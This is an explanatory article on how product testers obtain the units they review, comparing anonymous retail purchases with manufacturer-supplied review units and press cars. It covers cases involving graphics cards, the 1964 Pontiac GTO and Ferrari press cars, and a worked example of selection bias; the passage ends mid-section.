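# Anonymous retail purchase and manufacturer-supplied samples in product testing

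## How testers get the products they test

Organizations that test consumer products get them in two main ways. Some buy them in shops without telling the seller or the maker that they are for testing. Others accept units that the maker lends or gives them, often before the product goes on sale. The difference matters because a maker that supplies the unit can choose which one to send.

Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products and publishes ratings, obtained the 2026 Mazda CX-5, a small SUV, both on loan and by purchase. It first borrowed one from Mazda and reviewed it in *2026 Mazda CX-5 Has a Roomy Interior But Lacks a Hybrid Version*, a first-drive review that came out before dealers had the car. The borrowed car was the top version, the Premium Plus, priced at $41,080 including paint and delivery. Consumer Reports later bought a mid-range version, the Preferred, anonymously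 from a dealer for $36,510, according to its *Mazda CX-5 Road Test*. Its staff put the new model through more than 50 tests and found that it took 9 seconds to reach 60 mph and averaged 26 miles per gallon.

The Premium Plus that Mazda lent has a driver assistance system that the Preferred lacks. The system keeps the car centered in its lane while a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. This doesn't imply that Mazda tampered with the car, but someone who read only the early review learned about a car that cost $4,570 more than the one the testers later bought.

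### Terms

A *retail sample* is a unit that a tester buys through an ordinary sales channel, at the normal price, when the maker cannot identify the buyer as a tester. The Preferred was a retail sample. A *review unit* is one that the maker lends or gives to a reviewer, often before the product goes on sale, as Mazda did with the Premium Plus. A phone maker may ask one reviewer to send the unit on to the next, and small brands often let reviewers keep a product in return for a promise to review it, as PhoneArena's *Why many flagship phone reviews drop at the same time* explains.

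Carmakers keep a *press fleet*, a stock of cars that they lend to journalists. In the US, regional companies look after these cars. TFLcar's *The Automotive Press Fleet Revealed* profiles one in Denver that stores, maintains and cleans the cars and hands them out to journalists in the Rocky Mountain region. The Truth About Cars' *How the Press Loan System Works* (2020) describes how journalists borrow the cars. A journalist needs separate approval from each carmaker and signs a loan agreement for every car. Loans typically last a week, and carmakers seem to expect 75 to 80 percent of them to result in a review. After a certain mileage, a car leaves the fleet, usually for auction.

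An *embargo* is an agreed time before which a reviewer with early access may not publish. The games site Kotaku often gets early copies under embargo, and publishers sometimes ask it not to reveal parts of the story or gameplay. For graphics cards, the embargo terms are in non-disclosure agreements. Reviewers sign dozens of these a year, according to the hardware site TechPowerUp.

Reviewers have a commercial reason to accept early copies under embargo. According to XboxEra's *What the hell is a review embargo anyway* (2025), reviews get most of their readers when the embargo ends, and a site that publishes a day or two late may get almost none. The embargo date also matters to buyers. In August 2021, the publisher of a *No More Heroes* game told reviewers to wait until nine hours after its release, so the first customers would have bought the game without seeing a review. After complaints,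 the publisher moved the embargo to the minute of launch, as Axios reported in *A game review, with one less string attached* (2021).

A *golden sample* is a unit chosen because it performs better than typical units of the same model. A reviewer who has only one review unit usually cannot tell whether it is a golden sample, because they have no other unit to compare it with.

### From one unit to every unit

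A tester measures one unit or a few, but readers apply the verdict to the model, and so to the unit they will buy. The verdict therefore depends on the assumption that the tested unit resembles the units on sale.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a guide for organizations that compare products, *Comparative testing of consumer products and related services* (2017). Under the guide, a comparative test often uses a single sample, and the tester presumes that every sample falls within the manufacturer's quality limits. If there is substantial doubt, the tester should get another sample. The guide classes measuring many units of one model to see how consistent its quality is as quality control, not comparative testing. Its sampling clause supports the presumption by recommending that testers randomly select samples that are the same as those available to consumers and take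 care that nobody introduces "special samples".

Units of the same model vary a little. A tester who picks one at random may get a good one or a bad one, but over many products these errors favor no brand. When the maker picks, it can send a better-than-average unit every time. If performance follows a bell curve, the best of ten units will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. That unit is still within the manufacturer's quality limits, so choosing it satisfies the guide's presumption about quality but violates its rule on random selection.

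A review of a manufacturer-supplied unit may not reflect the units on sale. The manufacturer may have selected or specially prepared the unit, or may change the product after the review. The reviewer's access to units may also depend on how the reviewer behaves.

A manufacturer can bias a test through **selection**, without tampering with the product. It can measure several finished units and send out the best or, more easily, choose which version of the product to send. Consumer Reports buys its cars partly to test the trim and options that people actually choose, rather than the "special versions that manufacturers want to showcase". RTINGS.com's *Out-of-Spec Policy* (2024) reflects a similar concern. The review site buys its own units to avoid the best-case results that "cherry-picked units" would give. The important thing is that the manufacturer doesn't choose the unit, and buying it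 is only the most common way to ensure this. ADAC, the German motoring club, normally buys anonymously, but when it can't, it draws units at random from a larger batch.

**Special preparation** is anything the maker does to a test unit that it does not do to ordinary stock. Examples would be an engine adjusted for the press or a phone with software that no customer receives. Some preparation is harmless, such as cleaning and servicing a press car between loans, which is roughly what a careful owner would do. A non-standard unit does not always flatter the product, because makers in a hurry before a launch sometimes send out preproduction units with unfinished hardware or software. The reviewer then has to guess which faults the maker will fix in time. VentureBeat's *Why beta hardware can ruin reviews* describes its columnist's policy of avoiding reviews based solely on unfinished products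 and asking companies that send one to supply the final version well before the embargo ends.

**A later change** to a product can make a review misleading even if the review unit was typical when it arrived. The maker may switch to different parts without announcing it or changing the name and model number, which is called a *silent component substitution*. A software update can also make the product better or worse. Buying the unit does not by itself protect against these changes, since a product can change after a purchase as easily as after a loan. However, a tester who buys can return to the shop and buy another unit without asking the maker for anything. The ISO/IEC guide addresses the problem mainly through dates. Reports should make clear when the testers acquired their samples, and the product should, as far as possible, still be available when the results are published.

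**Conditional access** affects the review without changing the unit. If a maker sends ordinary units only to reviewers who have pleased it before, each measurement may be correct. But the published reviews will still lean in the maker's favor, because harsh critics get no units and others may soften their judgment to keep receiving them.

Sources disagree about how often this happens. In one article, The Truth About Cars maintains that carmakers don't pressure journalists to write positive reviews, and that a company that cut off a harsh but fair critic would only hurt itself by losing coverage. But the site also suspects that some carmakers are reluctant to lend it cars, possibly because of its history. Stereophile's *When Things Go Wrong* recalls that the magazine adopted a formal policy on faulty samples in late 1988, partly because it had discovered that reviewers and editors at other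 audio magazines "too often appeared to collude with manufacturers". Under the policy, once a writer had begun a review, nothing could stop it from eventually being published.

### The case for supplied units

Most reviewers use samples supplied by manufacturers, for substantial reasons. Caleb Denison, who reviews televisions for the technology site Digital Trends, explains these reasons in full in *Why we don't buy the TVs we review*.

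Manufacturer-supplied samples let testers start sooner than retail purchases do. Denison can often get a television before it is in the shops. Consumer Reports, by contrast, could not buy a Mazda CX-5 until dealers had it, and its procedure then called for 2,000 miles of driving to break the car in before formal testing could start. Anyone who wanted to buy a CX-5 in the first weeks had to rely on reports of early drives. Consumer Reports buys every car it rates, but it evidently thought a loaned CX-5 was worth having for an early drive.

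Buying televisions for review is also expensive, and the reviewer has to get rid of each set afterwards. Denison's studio has room for three boxed sets at most, so buying would mean paying for a storage unit, insurance, freight for large and fragile goods, and a full-time organizer, as well as taking a loss on each resale. Denison estimates the cost at no less than $85,000 a year. Past a certain number of sales, the site might also run into legal trouble as an unauthorized reseller. Returning the sets instead would not work for long, since Denison estimates that a shop would blacklist the buyer after two rounds.

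That estimate covers one reviewer and one type of product. If Denison could buy televisions, the other editors would want to buy computers and the other products they cover, and the publication could not afford it. Denison acknowledges that RTINGS.com and Consumer Reports do buy, but says they have a different business model and are very much in the minority. A rule that only purchased units may be reviewed would leave readers with far fewer reviews, and in some product groups perhaps none. More faults would then go unreported, since several reviewers who use the same product in different ways will notice different faults. Having more reviewers does less to correct the bias from hand-picked units, because ten reviewers who each receive one will all err in the same direction.

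Contact with the maker also has technical value. Denison can ask the engineers who designed a television hard questions and get quick answers. Reviewers also report faults, which the maker can correct in a software update before the sets reach people's homes or soon after, and this benefits even customers who never read the review. Some televisions are too large or too expensive for the maker to ship to any reviewer, so journalists see them only at workshops that the brand hosts. Denison gives $30,000 as an example of what such a set would cost to buy.

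Denison gives three answers to the concern that manufacturers send reviewers "golden samples", their best units. Some review units arrived with visible flaws, such as an uneven picture or faulty processing, and Denison reported them. Denison also judges that the variation between two units of one model is too small to close the gap to the next model up. Finally, if every brand sends its best unit, the comparison between brands remains fair.

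The flawed units are decent evidence that brands do not screen everything they send, but they are little help in judging the units that arrived in good condition. The point about variation is based on experience rather than measurements, and it concerns models a full step apart in a brand's range. Two rival televisions at the same price may differ much less. The fairness argument works only if all brands select equally hard, which a reviewer cannot check. Even then, only the ranking would be reliable, because the brightness and uniformity figures would describe the best units rather than the one a buyer is likely to get.

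### Two organizations that buy

Consumer Reports' founders chartered it as Consumers Union on February 6, 1936, according to its *90 Years of Impact*. The first issue of its magazine came out that May, with articles on milk, stockings and cleaning products, its president writes in *Keeping Our Promise to You* (Radford, 2026). The organization carries no advertising, pays for its purchases mostly with money from members and donors, and budgets more than $30 million a year to test, rate and review over 10,000 products and services, according to its *Research & Testing*.

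Stiftung Warentest is a Berlin foundation that the German federal parliament established in 1964. Its staff buy products anonymously in shops, independent laboratories test them to its specifications, and it publishes the verdicts in magazines without advertising. It has carried out about 6,800 product tests. The federal government supported it with grants until its endowment was complete in 2023, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023).

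Outside evaluators of AI models face a similar choice. They can pay for the service that any customer gets or accept access that the developer arranges, and findings from one may not hold for the other.

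## Review units and press cars that are better than the product on sale

A maker can make a review unit outperform the ones in the shops by picking out a good one or altering an ordinary one. Outsiders can rarely prove selection, because a hand-picked unit, or golden sample, has the same parts and software as any other and may be faster by luck. Alterations leave evidence, such as different chip settings or a different engine. There is solid evidence that MSI, ASUS and Pontiac sent out altered units. AMD and Nvidia were suspected of selecting theirs, but nobody has proved it, and Ferrari denies what a well-known road tester wrote about its cars.

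### Why graphics cards of one model differ

A graphics card's speed depends mainly on its graphics processor, or GPU, the chip that calculates the images on the screen. Chips made to the same design vary slightly. One may need a higher voltage than another to run at the same speed, so it draws more power and gives off more heat. Manufacturers test finished chips and sort them by quality, which is called binning, and often sell the weaker ones as a cheaper model. Chips sold as the same model still vary somewhat.

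How much of this variation a buyer notices depends on how the card sets its clock speed, the number of cycles the chip completes each second, in megahertz (MHz). The variation was unusually visible in AMD's Radeon R9 290X, which went on sale in autumn 2013. AMD designed the cards in this series to run at 94°C during games, according to Legit Reviews' *AMD Radeon R9 290X Press Sample Versus Retail*. They raise or lower their clock speed to hold that temperature, up to a set maximum. A card with a cool-running chip or a strong fan can stay near the maximum, while one with a hotter chip or a weaker fan slows down. Tom's Hardware's *The Cause Of And Fix For Radeon R9 290X And 290 Inconsistency* gives the range as 727 to 1000 MHz. AMD supplied the site with two cards before the launch, and even those ran at slightly different speeds.

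Review cards and retail cards can differ in their settings as well as their chips. Every graphics card has built-in software, called firmware or BIOS, that sets its clock speeds, power limits and fan behavior. A maker can load one version onto the cards it sends to reviewers and another onto the cards it sells, and the cards will look the same from outside. The driver, a program on the user's computer, can also change how the fan runs, and owners can get such a change by installing a driver update.

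Firmware is easy to copy from one graphics card to another, which technicians call flashing, so testers can use it to find out why a review card is faster than a retail card. If the gap closes once both cards have the same firmware, the settings caused it; otherwise, the cause is in the hardware, perhaps a better chip or fan.

### Faster default settings from MSI and ASUS

In June 2016, TechPowerUp's *MSI and ASUS Send VGA Review Samples with Higher Clocks* described a difference between review and retail units of the GeForce GTX 1080 Gaming X, a graphics card that MSI builds around an Nvidia chip. The card has three speed profiles. Silent mode runs it at Nvidia's reference speed. Gaming mode has a base clock of 1683 MHz and a boost clock, a higher speed for when conditions allow, of 1822 MHz. OC (overclocking) mode raises these to 1708 and 1847 MHz. The card that MSI sent to TechPowerUp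 started in OC mode, while retail cards start in Gaming mode and their owners have to install an MSI program to switch to OC mode.

TechPowerUp compared its review card with readings from a retail card that a user called Nizzen supplied. It then flashed the retail firmware onto the review card, and the clock speeds changed to match the retail readings exactly. This showed that the review card had shipped with different firmware, which set the higher speed.

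The extra 25 MHz was only about 1.5 percent of the base clock, and TechPowerUp estimated that it could change performance by around 1 percent. But several companies sell cards with the same Nvidia chip, and these cards perform so similarly that 1 percent can decide which one comes first in a chart. TechPowerUp complained that readers who compared reviews would think one company's card was faster when only its default setting was different. It also worried that a company willing to adjust the clock speed for reviewers might later send them cards with a quieter fan profile or different power management.

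Some TechPowerUp readers were unimpressed by the charge against MSI. One pointed out that anyone who bought the card could get the same speed by installing the program and clicking a button, and asked why reviewers refused to do so. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why MSI set reviewers' cards differently from customers'. TechPowerUp thought the most likely reason was that reviewers seldom install bundled software, so they measure a card's default speed. If MSI believed OC mode was the right way to run the card, it could have made that the default for everyone.

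TechPowerUp checked its earlier reviews and found that MSI had been changing the settings on review cards for years. ASUS seemed to have started only recently, and some cards from both companies had ordinary settings. Neither company had commented when the article came out. Although the site specializes in examining graphics cards, the small alteration went unnoticed for years, and readings from a single purchased card were enough to expose it.

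### The dispute over AMD's Radeon R9 290X

The 2013 argument about AMD's cards involved much larger differences and ended less clearly. It began with Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon R9 290 Review*, in which Chris Angelini found that the R9 290 AMD had sent was typically faster than a 290X he had bought from the online retailer Newegg. The 290X should have been faster, because the R9 290, a $400 card, used a trimmed-down version of the 290X's chip. Angelini called the press card "a stallion" and the retail card "a dud". Once hot, the retail card fell to 727 MHz, the bottom of its range, and stayed there.

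Angelini concluded that Tom's Hardware could buy more 290X cards to see what customers were getting, but that without a retail R9 290 it couldn't tell whether buyers of that card would get one that ran near the top of its range, 947 MHz, or near the bottom, 662 MHz. The site showed its findings to AMD before publication, and AMD insisted that something was wrong with the retail cards.

AMD then denied sending reviewers golden samples, as Tyson (2013) reported on November 6 in *AMD denies sending 'golden sample' R290 cards to reviewers*. AMD said that a single media outlet had "uniquely reported" the problem and that it was trying to get the cards for analysis. It also acknowledged some variability and promised a driver update to reduce it. In the passages Tyson quotes, AMD does not explain how it chose the cards for the press.

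#### The fans and the driver update

AMD traced the variation to the fans. The 290X's software set fan speed as a percentage, capped at 40 percent in the standard "Quiet mode", but two fans at 40 percent can turn at different speeds. A slower fan removes less heat, so the chip reaches 94°C sooner and the card lowers its clock speed. PC Perspective's *Catalyst 13.11 V9.2* (2013) mentions 290X cards with fans at only 1850 RPM, 16 percent below the speed that AMD said it had intended. The site thought this meant either that the hardware varied dramatically or that quality checks were lacking.

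The new driver controlled the fan by its actual speed instead, which AnandTech expected to reduce the variation (*AMD Changes 290 Series Fan Algorithms & About That 290 Conclusion*). AMD set the target at 2200 RPM for the 290X in Quiet mode and 2650 RPM for the R9 290, according to the statement in HotHardware's *AMD Releases Catalyst 13.11 Beta 9.2 Driver to Address Radeon R9 290*. Tom's Hardware installed the driver on three cards and found that all three fans now ran at around 2200 RPM.

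The update was a real fix because it brought slow retail cards closer to the card that reviewers had praised, but it also made the published reviews less accurate. The new target was about 150 RPM higher than the press card's fan speed before the update, so AMD had not simply matched the retail cards to the press card. Customers who updated got a card that could hold its speed for longer but was louder and used more power than the one in the reviews.

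#### What other sites found

The most informative comparison was by Legit Reviews, which tested its press card from AMD against a retail Sapphire 290X bought from Newegg. Both used a later driver than the one with the fan fix. The testers recorded 90 seconds of the game *Battlefield 4* with the air in the computer case at three temperatures. When the cards started cold, they performed almost alike. Both held 1000 MHz throughout at the two lower temperatures, but at the highest, the retail card slowed down noticeably earlier.

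The testers then played the game for about 20 minutes to warm the cards to their working temperature and repeated the measurements. The table shows how long each card stayed at 1000 MHz.

| Air temperature in the case | Press card | Retail card |
|---|---|---|
| 18°C | nearly 45 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 27°C | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 33°C | 4 seconds | never reached 1000 MHz |

At 33°C, the press card averaged 881 MHz and the retail card 753 MHz, which Legit Reviews calculated as a 14.5 percent difference. A reviewer who ran only short tests on a cold card would have missed nearly all of the difference. PC Perspective's *Another retail card reveals the results* (2013) likewise complains that the 290 series' clock speeds varied so much between a cold and a hot card that common testing methods no longer worked well.

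Legit Reviews then noticed that the firmware on its two cards had the same version number but different part numbers, so it copied the press card's firmware onto the retail card. In the hot test, the retail card had averaged 65.5 frames per second and the press card 73.6. With the press card's firmware, the retail card averaged 72.5. The firmware therefore accounted for about 7 of the 8 frames per second between the cards, and a better chip or fan could explain only the rest.

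For this pair of cards, the golden-sample theory looks wrong, or at least mostly unnecessary, because the press card was faster due to its settings. AMD may have done this deliberately by writing special firmware for reviewers, as MSI did. It may instead have revised the firmware between the first cards and the later ones, or Sapphire's cards may have carried a different version from the start. Legit Reviews had only one card of each kind, so it could not tell which explanation was correct.

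Other comparisons showed smaller gaps. Wccftech's *Retail AMD Radeon R9 290X End Up With Frequency Variance Issues* reports a clock speed difference of up to 6.5 percent, from tests by PC Perspective. Megalomaniac, a hardware forum user, reported that the website The Tech Report had found about 10 percent.

The Swedish site SweClockers also compared a press card with a retail one, as DVHardware noted. According to a translation posted on TechPowerUp, the fan ran at about 1920 RPM on the retail card, from PowerColor, and at 2020 RPM on the press card. A reader's comment under the Tom's Hardware review probably describes the same test, although it calls the site Swiss. It reports that the two cards performed almost identically in "Uber mode", a setting that lets the fan turn faster, and that the press card led by a few percent on average in Quiet mode. That pattern fits AMD's account, because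 differences between fans should matter less when the fan has capacity to spare.

Readers of Tyson's article quoted a contrary result posted by "Gibbo", whom one of them identified as the managing director of the retailer Overclockers UK. Gibbo had taken an Asus card and a Sapphire card from the warehouse, and both beat the company's press card. He concluded that the talk of golden samples was "absolute rubbish". A retailer with a warehouse full of these cards had an obvious interest in saying so. The test also measured how far the cards could run above their normal speed, and most customers would not run them that way.

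The press card came out ahead in most of these tests, more often than one would expect if AMD had drawn press cards at random from the same stock as retail cards. But the tests weren't independent. Several sites looked for a difference because Tom's Hardware had found one, and a site that found nothing had less reason to publish. The early press cards and the later retail cards may also have come from different production runs. Some press cards were faster than some retail cards, and fans and firmware explain much of the gap, but nobody showed that AMD had measured its cards and sent out the best.

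### Nvidia's "Press Build" chips

A similar suspicion arose in January 2025, when TechPowerUp published a photograph of the chip inside its review unit of the RTX 5090 Founders Edition, the version of the card that Nvidia sells under its own name. The chip had the words "Press Build" below its model number. The analyst Ian Cutress joked on X that the words meant Nvidia had picked the chips by quality.

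Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the "Press Build" mark on some early RTX 5090 chips is "related to intended use" and that these chips perform identically to retail ones. In *Nvidia says 'Press Build'-stamped GPU dies in RTX 5090s are not juiced*, Aaron Klotz suggests the mark may only mean that Nvidia, which expected the cards to be in short supply, set chips aside to make sure reviewers got theirs on time. Klotz adds that some reviewers of the previous model, the RTX 4090, had received qualification samples, which were not retail products either.

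The label proves only that Nvidia decided in advance which chips would go to the press. The label would look the same whether the company took the first chips off the line or the best ones. Comments under the article offer some support for the idea that Nvidia did not pick the best chips. One reader noted that reviewers already had 5090 cards from other brands, without the label, and could compare them directly, so sending better chips would have been a very clumsy way to cheat. Another commenter, JarredWaltonGPU, had heard that only a limited number of the Founders Edition cards had the label and guessed that it had to do with customs.

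Klotz did not treat Nvidia's answer as proof. If the Founders Edition results later looked too good beside those of the partner cards, that would suggest selected chips, though the comparison would be imperfect because partner cards have different coolers and settings. Buying several Founders Edition cards and testing them alongside the press card would be a better check, but no reviewer could do that before the card went on sale on January 30 at $1,999.

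### The engine in the 1964 Pontiac GTO

The most thorough alteration on record long predates these cards. In 1963, Jim Wangers, who worked for Pontiac's advertising agency, wanted to promote the new Pontiac GTO, a mid-size car with a large engine. That fall he persuaded David E. Davis Jr., the editor of *Car and Driver*, to compare it with the Ferrari GTO. Wangers supplied two Pontiacs for testing at the Daytona speedway between Christmas and New Year's Day. The blue one was for street driving, the road course and the handling tests, and the red one was only for acceleration runs.

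The largest engine a customer could order in a 1964 GTO was 389 cubic inches (6.4 liters). The red car left the assembly line with that engine, but Pontiac's engineers replaced it with a 421-cubic-inch engine (6.9 liters) from the larger Catalina, as Hagerty's *Jim Wangers’ secretly-prepped ‘64 GTO from Car and Driver’s cover is alive* recounts. They also installed a different gearbox and shorter gearing, which improves acceleration but lowers top speed. To save weight, Wangers had the factory leave out the sound insulation and the sealant that keeps water out of the seams. The build sheet, which Old Cars Weekly's *Car of the Week* describes, includes the instruction "delete all insulation". Wangers then ordered power steering, a power antenna and fancy hubcaps to make the car look like one from a dealer's stock.

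The magazine's staff timed the red car with stopwatches. It reached 60 mph in 4.6 seconds and 100 mph in 11.8, and the 100 mph time went on the cover of the March 1964 issue. No Ferrari took part, because the magazine couldn't get one to the track at the same time. Wangers knew the times were implausibly fast but kept quiet about the engine until he published a memoir in 1998.

*Car and Driver* did disclose that both cars were "Bobcats", meaning that a dealer called Royal Pontiac had tuned their engines, according to Curbside Classic (2018). Royal advertised its tuning kit to the public, so an owner could have bought the same treatment, but nobody could have ordered a GTO with the 421 engine. Accounts of the deception differ. Curbside Classic says both cars had a 421, whereas Hagerty and Old Cars Weekly say the blue car had the ordinary 389. Wangers's written admission mentions only the red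 car.

Other tests from the period give a rough idea of how much faster the changes made the car. A GTO tested by the magazine *Car Life*, with the stronger, 348-horsepower version of the 389, reached 60 mph in 6.6 seconds. Another magazine got 5.7 seconds, quite likely with the same car, and *Motor Trend* got 7.7 seconds in a convertible with the 325-horsepower version. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Car Life Road Test*, which collects these figures, also compares speeds at the end of a quarter-mile run, which are a better guide to an engine's power because they depend less on a clean start. The red car reached 115 mph, compared with 99 mph for *Car Life*'s GTO.

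Even these figures may overstate the performance of the GTO that people could buy. Pontiac's engineers "checked out" the *Car Life* car before releasing it, and Curbside Classic's *CC Tech* reports that many early GTO press cars received extra attention from Royal's mechanics, so there is no reliable figure for an untouched 1964 GTO to compare with the red car's. A magazine would have provided that figure if it had bought and tested a GTO from an ordinary dealer.

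The editors could also have been more suspicious. Curbside Classic argues that a simple calculation from the claimed power and the results of similar cars would have shown that the figures were impossible. But Pontiac and the magazine both benefited from a sensational story. Pontiac sold 32,450 GTOs by the end of the year, nearly seven times what General Motors had approved, and Auto123 partly credits the article.

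### Chris Harris and Ferrari's test cars

Wangers eventually confessed, but the case against Ferrari rests mostly on one critic's account. In February 2011, the British road tester Chris Harris published *How Ferrari Spins* on the car site Jalopnik. He accused Ferrari of preparing its press cars to do well in magazine tests and of controlling journalists' access so tightly that readers would soon be unable to trust what they read.

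According to an article quoted by MotoringBox, when Harris was due to test a Ferrari 599 GTB for the magazine *Autocar*, Ferrari wanted to know which track he would use. A colleague explained that the factory had to send a team there first to set up the car. By Harris's account, the team drove the car at the track for a day, crashed it, took it back to the factory for repairs, and returned for more testing before inviting him to drive this supposedly standard car.

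Harris gave several other examples. A 360 Modena from the press fleet reached 100 mph two seconds sooner than a customer's car he tested. At another magazine's test, the "standard" tires of a 430 Scuderia were so soft that they stuck to the rollers of a dynamometer, a machine that measures a car's power while it stands still. Ferrari would also bring two cars to the big European magazines' annual comparisons, one for straight-line runs and one for handling. A car set up for one of these jobs can do it better than a car that has to do both, and a customer gets only one car. Pontiac had similarly divided the work between its blue and red cars.

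The 360 Modena is the strongest of these examples because Harris could compare the press car with a customer's car. *The AutoCar Modena, looking back* (Some Guy in the sky, 2022), a post on the owners' forum FerrariChat, says that a Modena *Autocar* tested in 1999 with Harris's involvement reached 100 mph in 8.8 seconds and covered the quarter mile in 12.3 seconds. If this was the press car that Harris meant, the customer's car needed nearly 11 seconds to reach 100 mph. Harris allowed for some difference between individual cars, but two seconds is a lot to attribute to that. Still, he compared only one car of each kind, and he did not find an altered part, whereas TechPowerUp found altered firmware.

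Ferrari also made such comparisons difficult by requiring journalists to get the factory's permission to drive any current Ferrari road car, even a friend's. According to Harris, the factory would refuse, saying the car was of "unknown provenance". A concern about badly maintained cars would be reasonable, but a tester needs to drive a customer's car to find out whether the press car is typical, and journalists who obeyed the rule could not.

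About a month later, Ferrari's communications director, Stefano Lai, told *The Telegraph* that the charges were untrue. He added that such things did not matter to most Ferrari owners and that Harris had done "more harm to himself than Ferrari". Jalopnik's *How Ferrari Responds* quotes and disputes this reply. Its writer had heard dozens of similar stories from other journalists who had measured Ferrari press cars. The article gives no names or figures for these stories, so they add less to the case than one might expect from dozens of reports.

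Harris lost access to Ferrari's press cars after the article. Automotive Addicts reports that he bought a used 599 because it was the only way he could drive a Ferrari regularly. According to Motoring Research's *This is how Top Gear’s Chris Harris was BANNED from driving Ferraris*, in 2013 he reviewed a Ferrari-owned 458 Spider that the company had reportedly lent to the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, who passed it on. Ferrari made peace with Harris soon afterwards. GTspirit's *Chris Harris Goes Drifting in a Ferrari F12 Berlinetta!* (2013) reported that by October of that year the company had lent him an F12 Berlinetta and four spare sets of tires for a track video.

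### Maintenance, tuning and options

Carmakers have a reasonable case for preparing press cars. Many journalists drive them hard, and without fresh tires, new brake pads and regular servicing, the cars would soon be worse than a customer's. New engines also tend to loosen up over the first few thousand miles, so an unmodified car that has been run in properly may be quicker than one straight from the factory.

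Hooniverse's *The Ferrari Man Behind the Curtain, Acknowledge or Ignore?*, a response to Harris, goes further in defending the practice, arguing that all manufacturers give journalists specially prepared cars and that Ferrari just has more at stake. One of its readers argued that engineers who set up a car for a particular track only change adjustable settings, as an owner should before driving there. The claim about all manufacturers is probably too broad. In *'Ringers'*, a FerrariChat discussion, a user called MITengineer who had attended magazine tests recalled that some makers brought special cars, while others brought cars straight off the production line, such as the Corvette ZR-1.

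The argument about adjustment is better, and it suggests testing whether a buyer could get the same result from the product as sold, with the parts and settings that the maker offers to everyone. Servicing and tire pressures pass easily. MSI's faster profile passes only for buyers who install the program. The 421 engine in the GTO fails, as would tires that Ferrari didn't sell with the car. A visit from the factory's engineers is harder to judge, because they may change only what an owner could change, but few owners have their skill or a day at the track to find the best settings.

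A preparation that passes this test can still mislead readers if the reviewer doesn't mention it, because they will assume the product was in its normal state. Preparing the product also distorts comparisons when only one maker does it.

A maker can get much of the same benefit without modifying the car, by choosing its trim and options well. A stronger engine shortens acceleration times, grippier tires also help with braking and cornering, and stiffer suspension keeps the body steadier in bends. All of these may be on the price list, and the review may mention them. But readers tend to remember that the model handles well, and many will buy it without the options that made the test car do so.

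Besides the stronger engine, the GTO that *Car Life* tested had the optional stiffer suspension, which the magazine said "seems to do wonders", and optional brakes with metallic linings, which coped well. The magazine ended its review by calling the GTO "honest in performance", but a customer who ordered one without the options got softer suspension and the standard brakes, which the magazine considered too small for a car of that weight and speed.

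## What one tested unit can show

If *Car and Driver* had bought a GTO from an ordinary dealer, it would have timed one of the cars that customers could get. The next GTO on the lot might have been a little quicker or slower, and the magazine could not have known which was closer to the average.

*Bias* is error that pushes results in the same direction every time, so repeating the test doesn't remove it. *Random error* pushes some results up and others down, so it averages out over many tests. Hand-picked review units create bias. Buying in a shop removes that bias but leaves the random error.

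### A worked example

Suppose units of a model score 100 on average in some test, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of the units score between 97 and 103. Assume for now that the test is exact. The tester wants to publish a figure close to 100, because that is the best forecast for the unit a reader will buy.

A common measure of the typical error is the root-mean-square error. To get it, one squares the error of each test in a long series, averages the squares and takes the square root. It combines both kinds of error:

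typical error² = bias² + spread²

The bias is the distance between the average result and 100, and the spread is the standard deviation of the results. One random retail unit has no bias and a spread of 3, so its typical error is 3.

If the maker measures ten units and sends the reviewer the best one, the result will be about 104.6 on average, a bias of 4.6. The spread of results falls to about 1.8, because the best of ten is nearly always a good unit. But the typical error rises to about 4.9, the square root of 4.6² + 1.8².

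| What the tester measures | Average result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One random retail unit | 100 | 3.0 |
| The better of two units | 101.7 | 3.0 |
| The best of ten units | 104.6 | 4.9 |
| Three retail units, averaged | 100 | 1.7 |
| Ten retail units, averaged | 100 | 0.9 |

The better of two units has the same typical error as a random one. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the better and worse units of a pair typically miss 100 by the same amount, so each must have the typical error of a random unit. Over a hundred product reviews, though, the errors from random purchase would largely cancel, while a site that always used the better of two units would give scores 1.7 points too high on average.

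Averaging several retail units divides the random error by the square root of their number, so three units reduce it from 3 to 1.7. Asking the maker for more units doesn't help in the same way. If the maker measured thirty and sent the three best, they would average about 105. They would also agree closely with one another, which would make the wrong figure look more trustworthy.

### How much real units vary

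The standard deviation of 3 is invented, and the real figure depends on the product. Some of the best public data are about camera lenses. The rental company Lensrentals tested ten copies each of nearly 50 lens models (*Measuring Lens Variance*, 2015). Its staff excluded grossly faulty copies, then measured sharpness at 20 points across each lens in four rotations.

Some models varied much more from copy to copy than others. Among 24mm f/1.4 lenses, Canon's varied least and Rokinon's most. Wide-angle lenses generally varied more than longer ones. Lensrentals considers this variation one reason a reviewer may call a lens poor when others find it great. It also cautions that a large measured difference may barely show in a photograph.

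Graphics processors vary too. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured more than 90 percent of the GPUs in five large computing centers. Among GPUs of the same model in the same center, performance varied by 8 percent on average and by up to 22 percent, and some outliers were as much as 1.5 times slower than the median. These were data-center chips, so the figures may not carry over to gaming cards. Still, variation close to that size would far exceed the 1 percent that MSI's review cards may have gained from their faster default setting.

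Repeating a test on one unit gives a more precise result for that unit but does not show whether the unit is typical. *PRISM* (2025) measured variation both between units and between runs. In a matrix multiplication test on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs, the differences between units ranged from 1.64 to 14.04 percent. When the researchers ran each of their small benchmarks 1,000 times on one middle-ranking GPU, its timings varied by 0.98 to 6.46 percent. Averaging can remove the variation between runs but not the difference between units, because a GPU that deviates from the others does so consistently over time, according to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025).

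Measurement error also limits how much a maker can gain by selecting a unit. After Lensrentals (2011) published results for many copies of a lens, some people asked for one of the top three. The company retested two of those copies repeatedly and never got numbers quite as good as the first ones. A unit that comes first in a single round of tests is usually both good and lucky, and the luck won't carry over to the reviewer's test. If the maker's measurements in the worked example also had a standard deviation of 3, the true value of the unit it picked from ten would average about 103.3, not 104.6.

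### When selection cancels out in a comparison

Denison's argument that a comparison stays fair if every brand sends its best unit holds only if the makers choose from the same number of units and their products vary equally. If two makers each send the best of ten units and both models have a standard deviation of 3, both scores rise by an average of 4.6 and the average gap between them stays the same.

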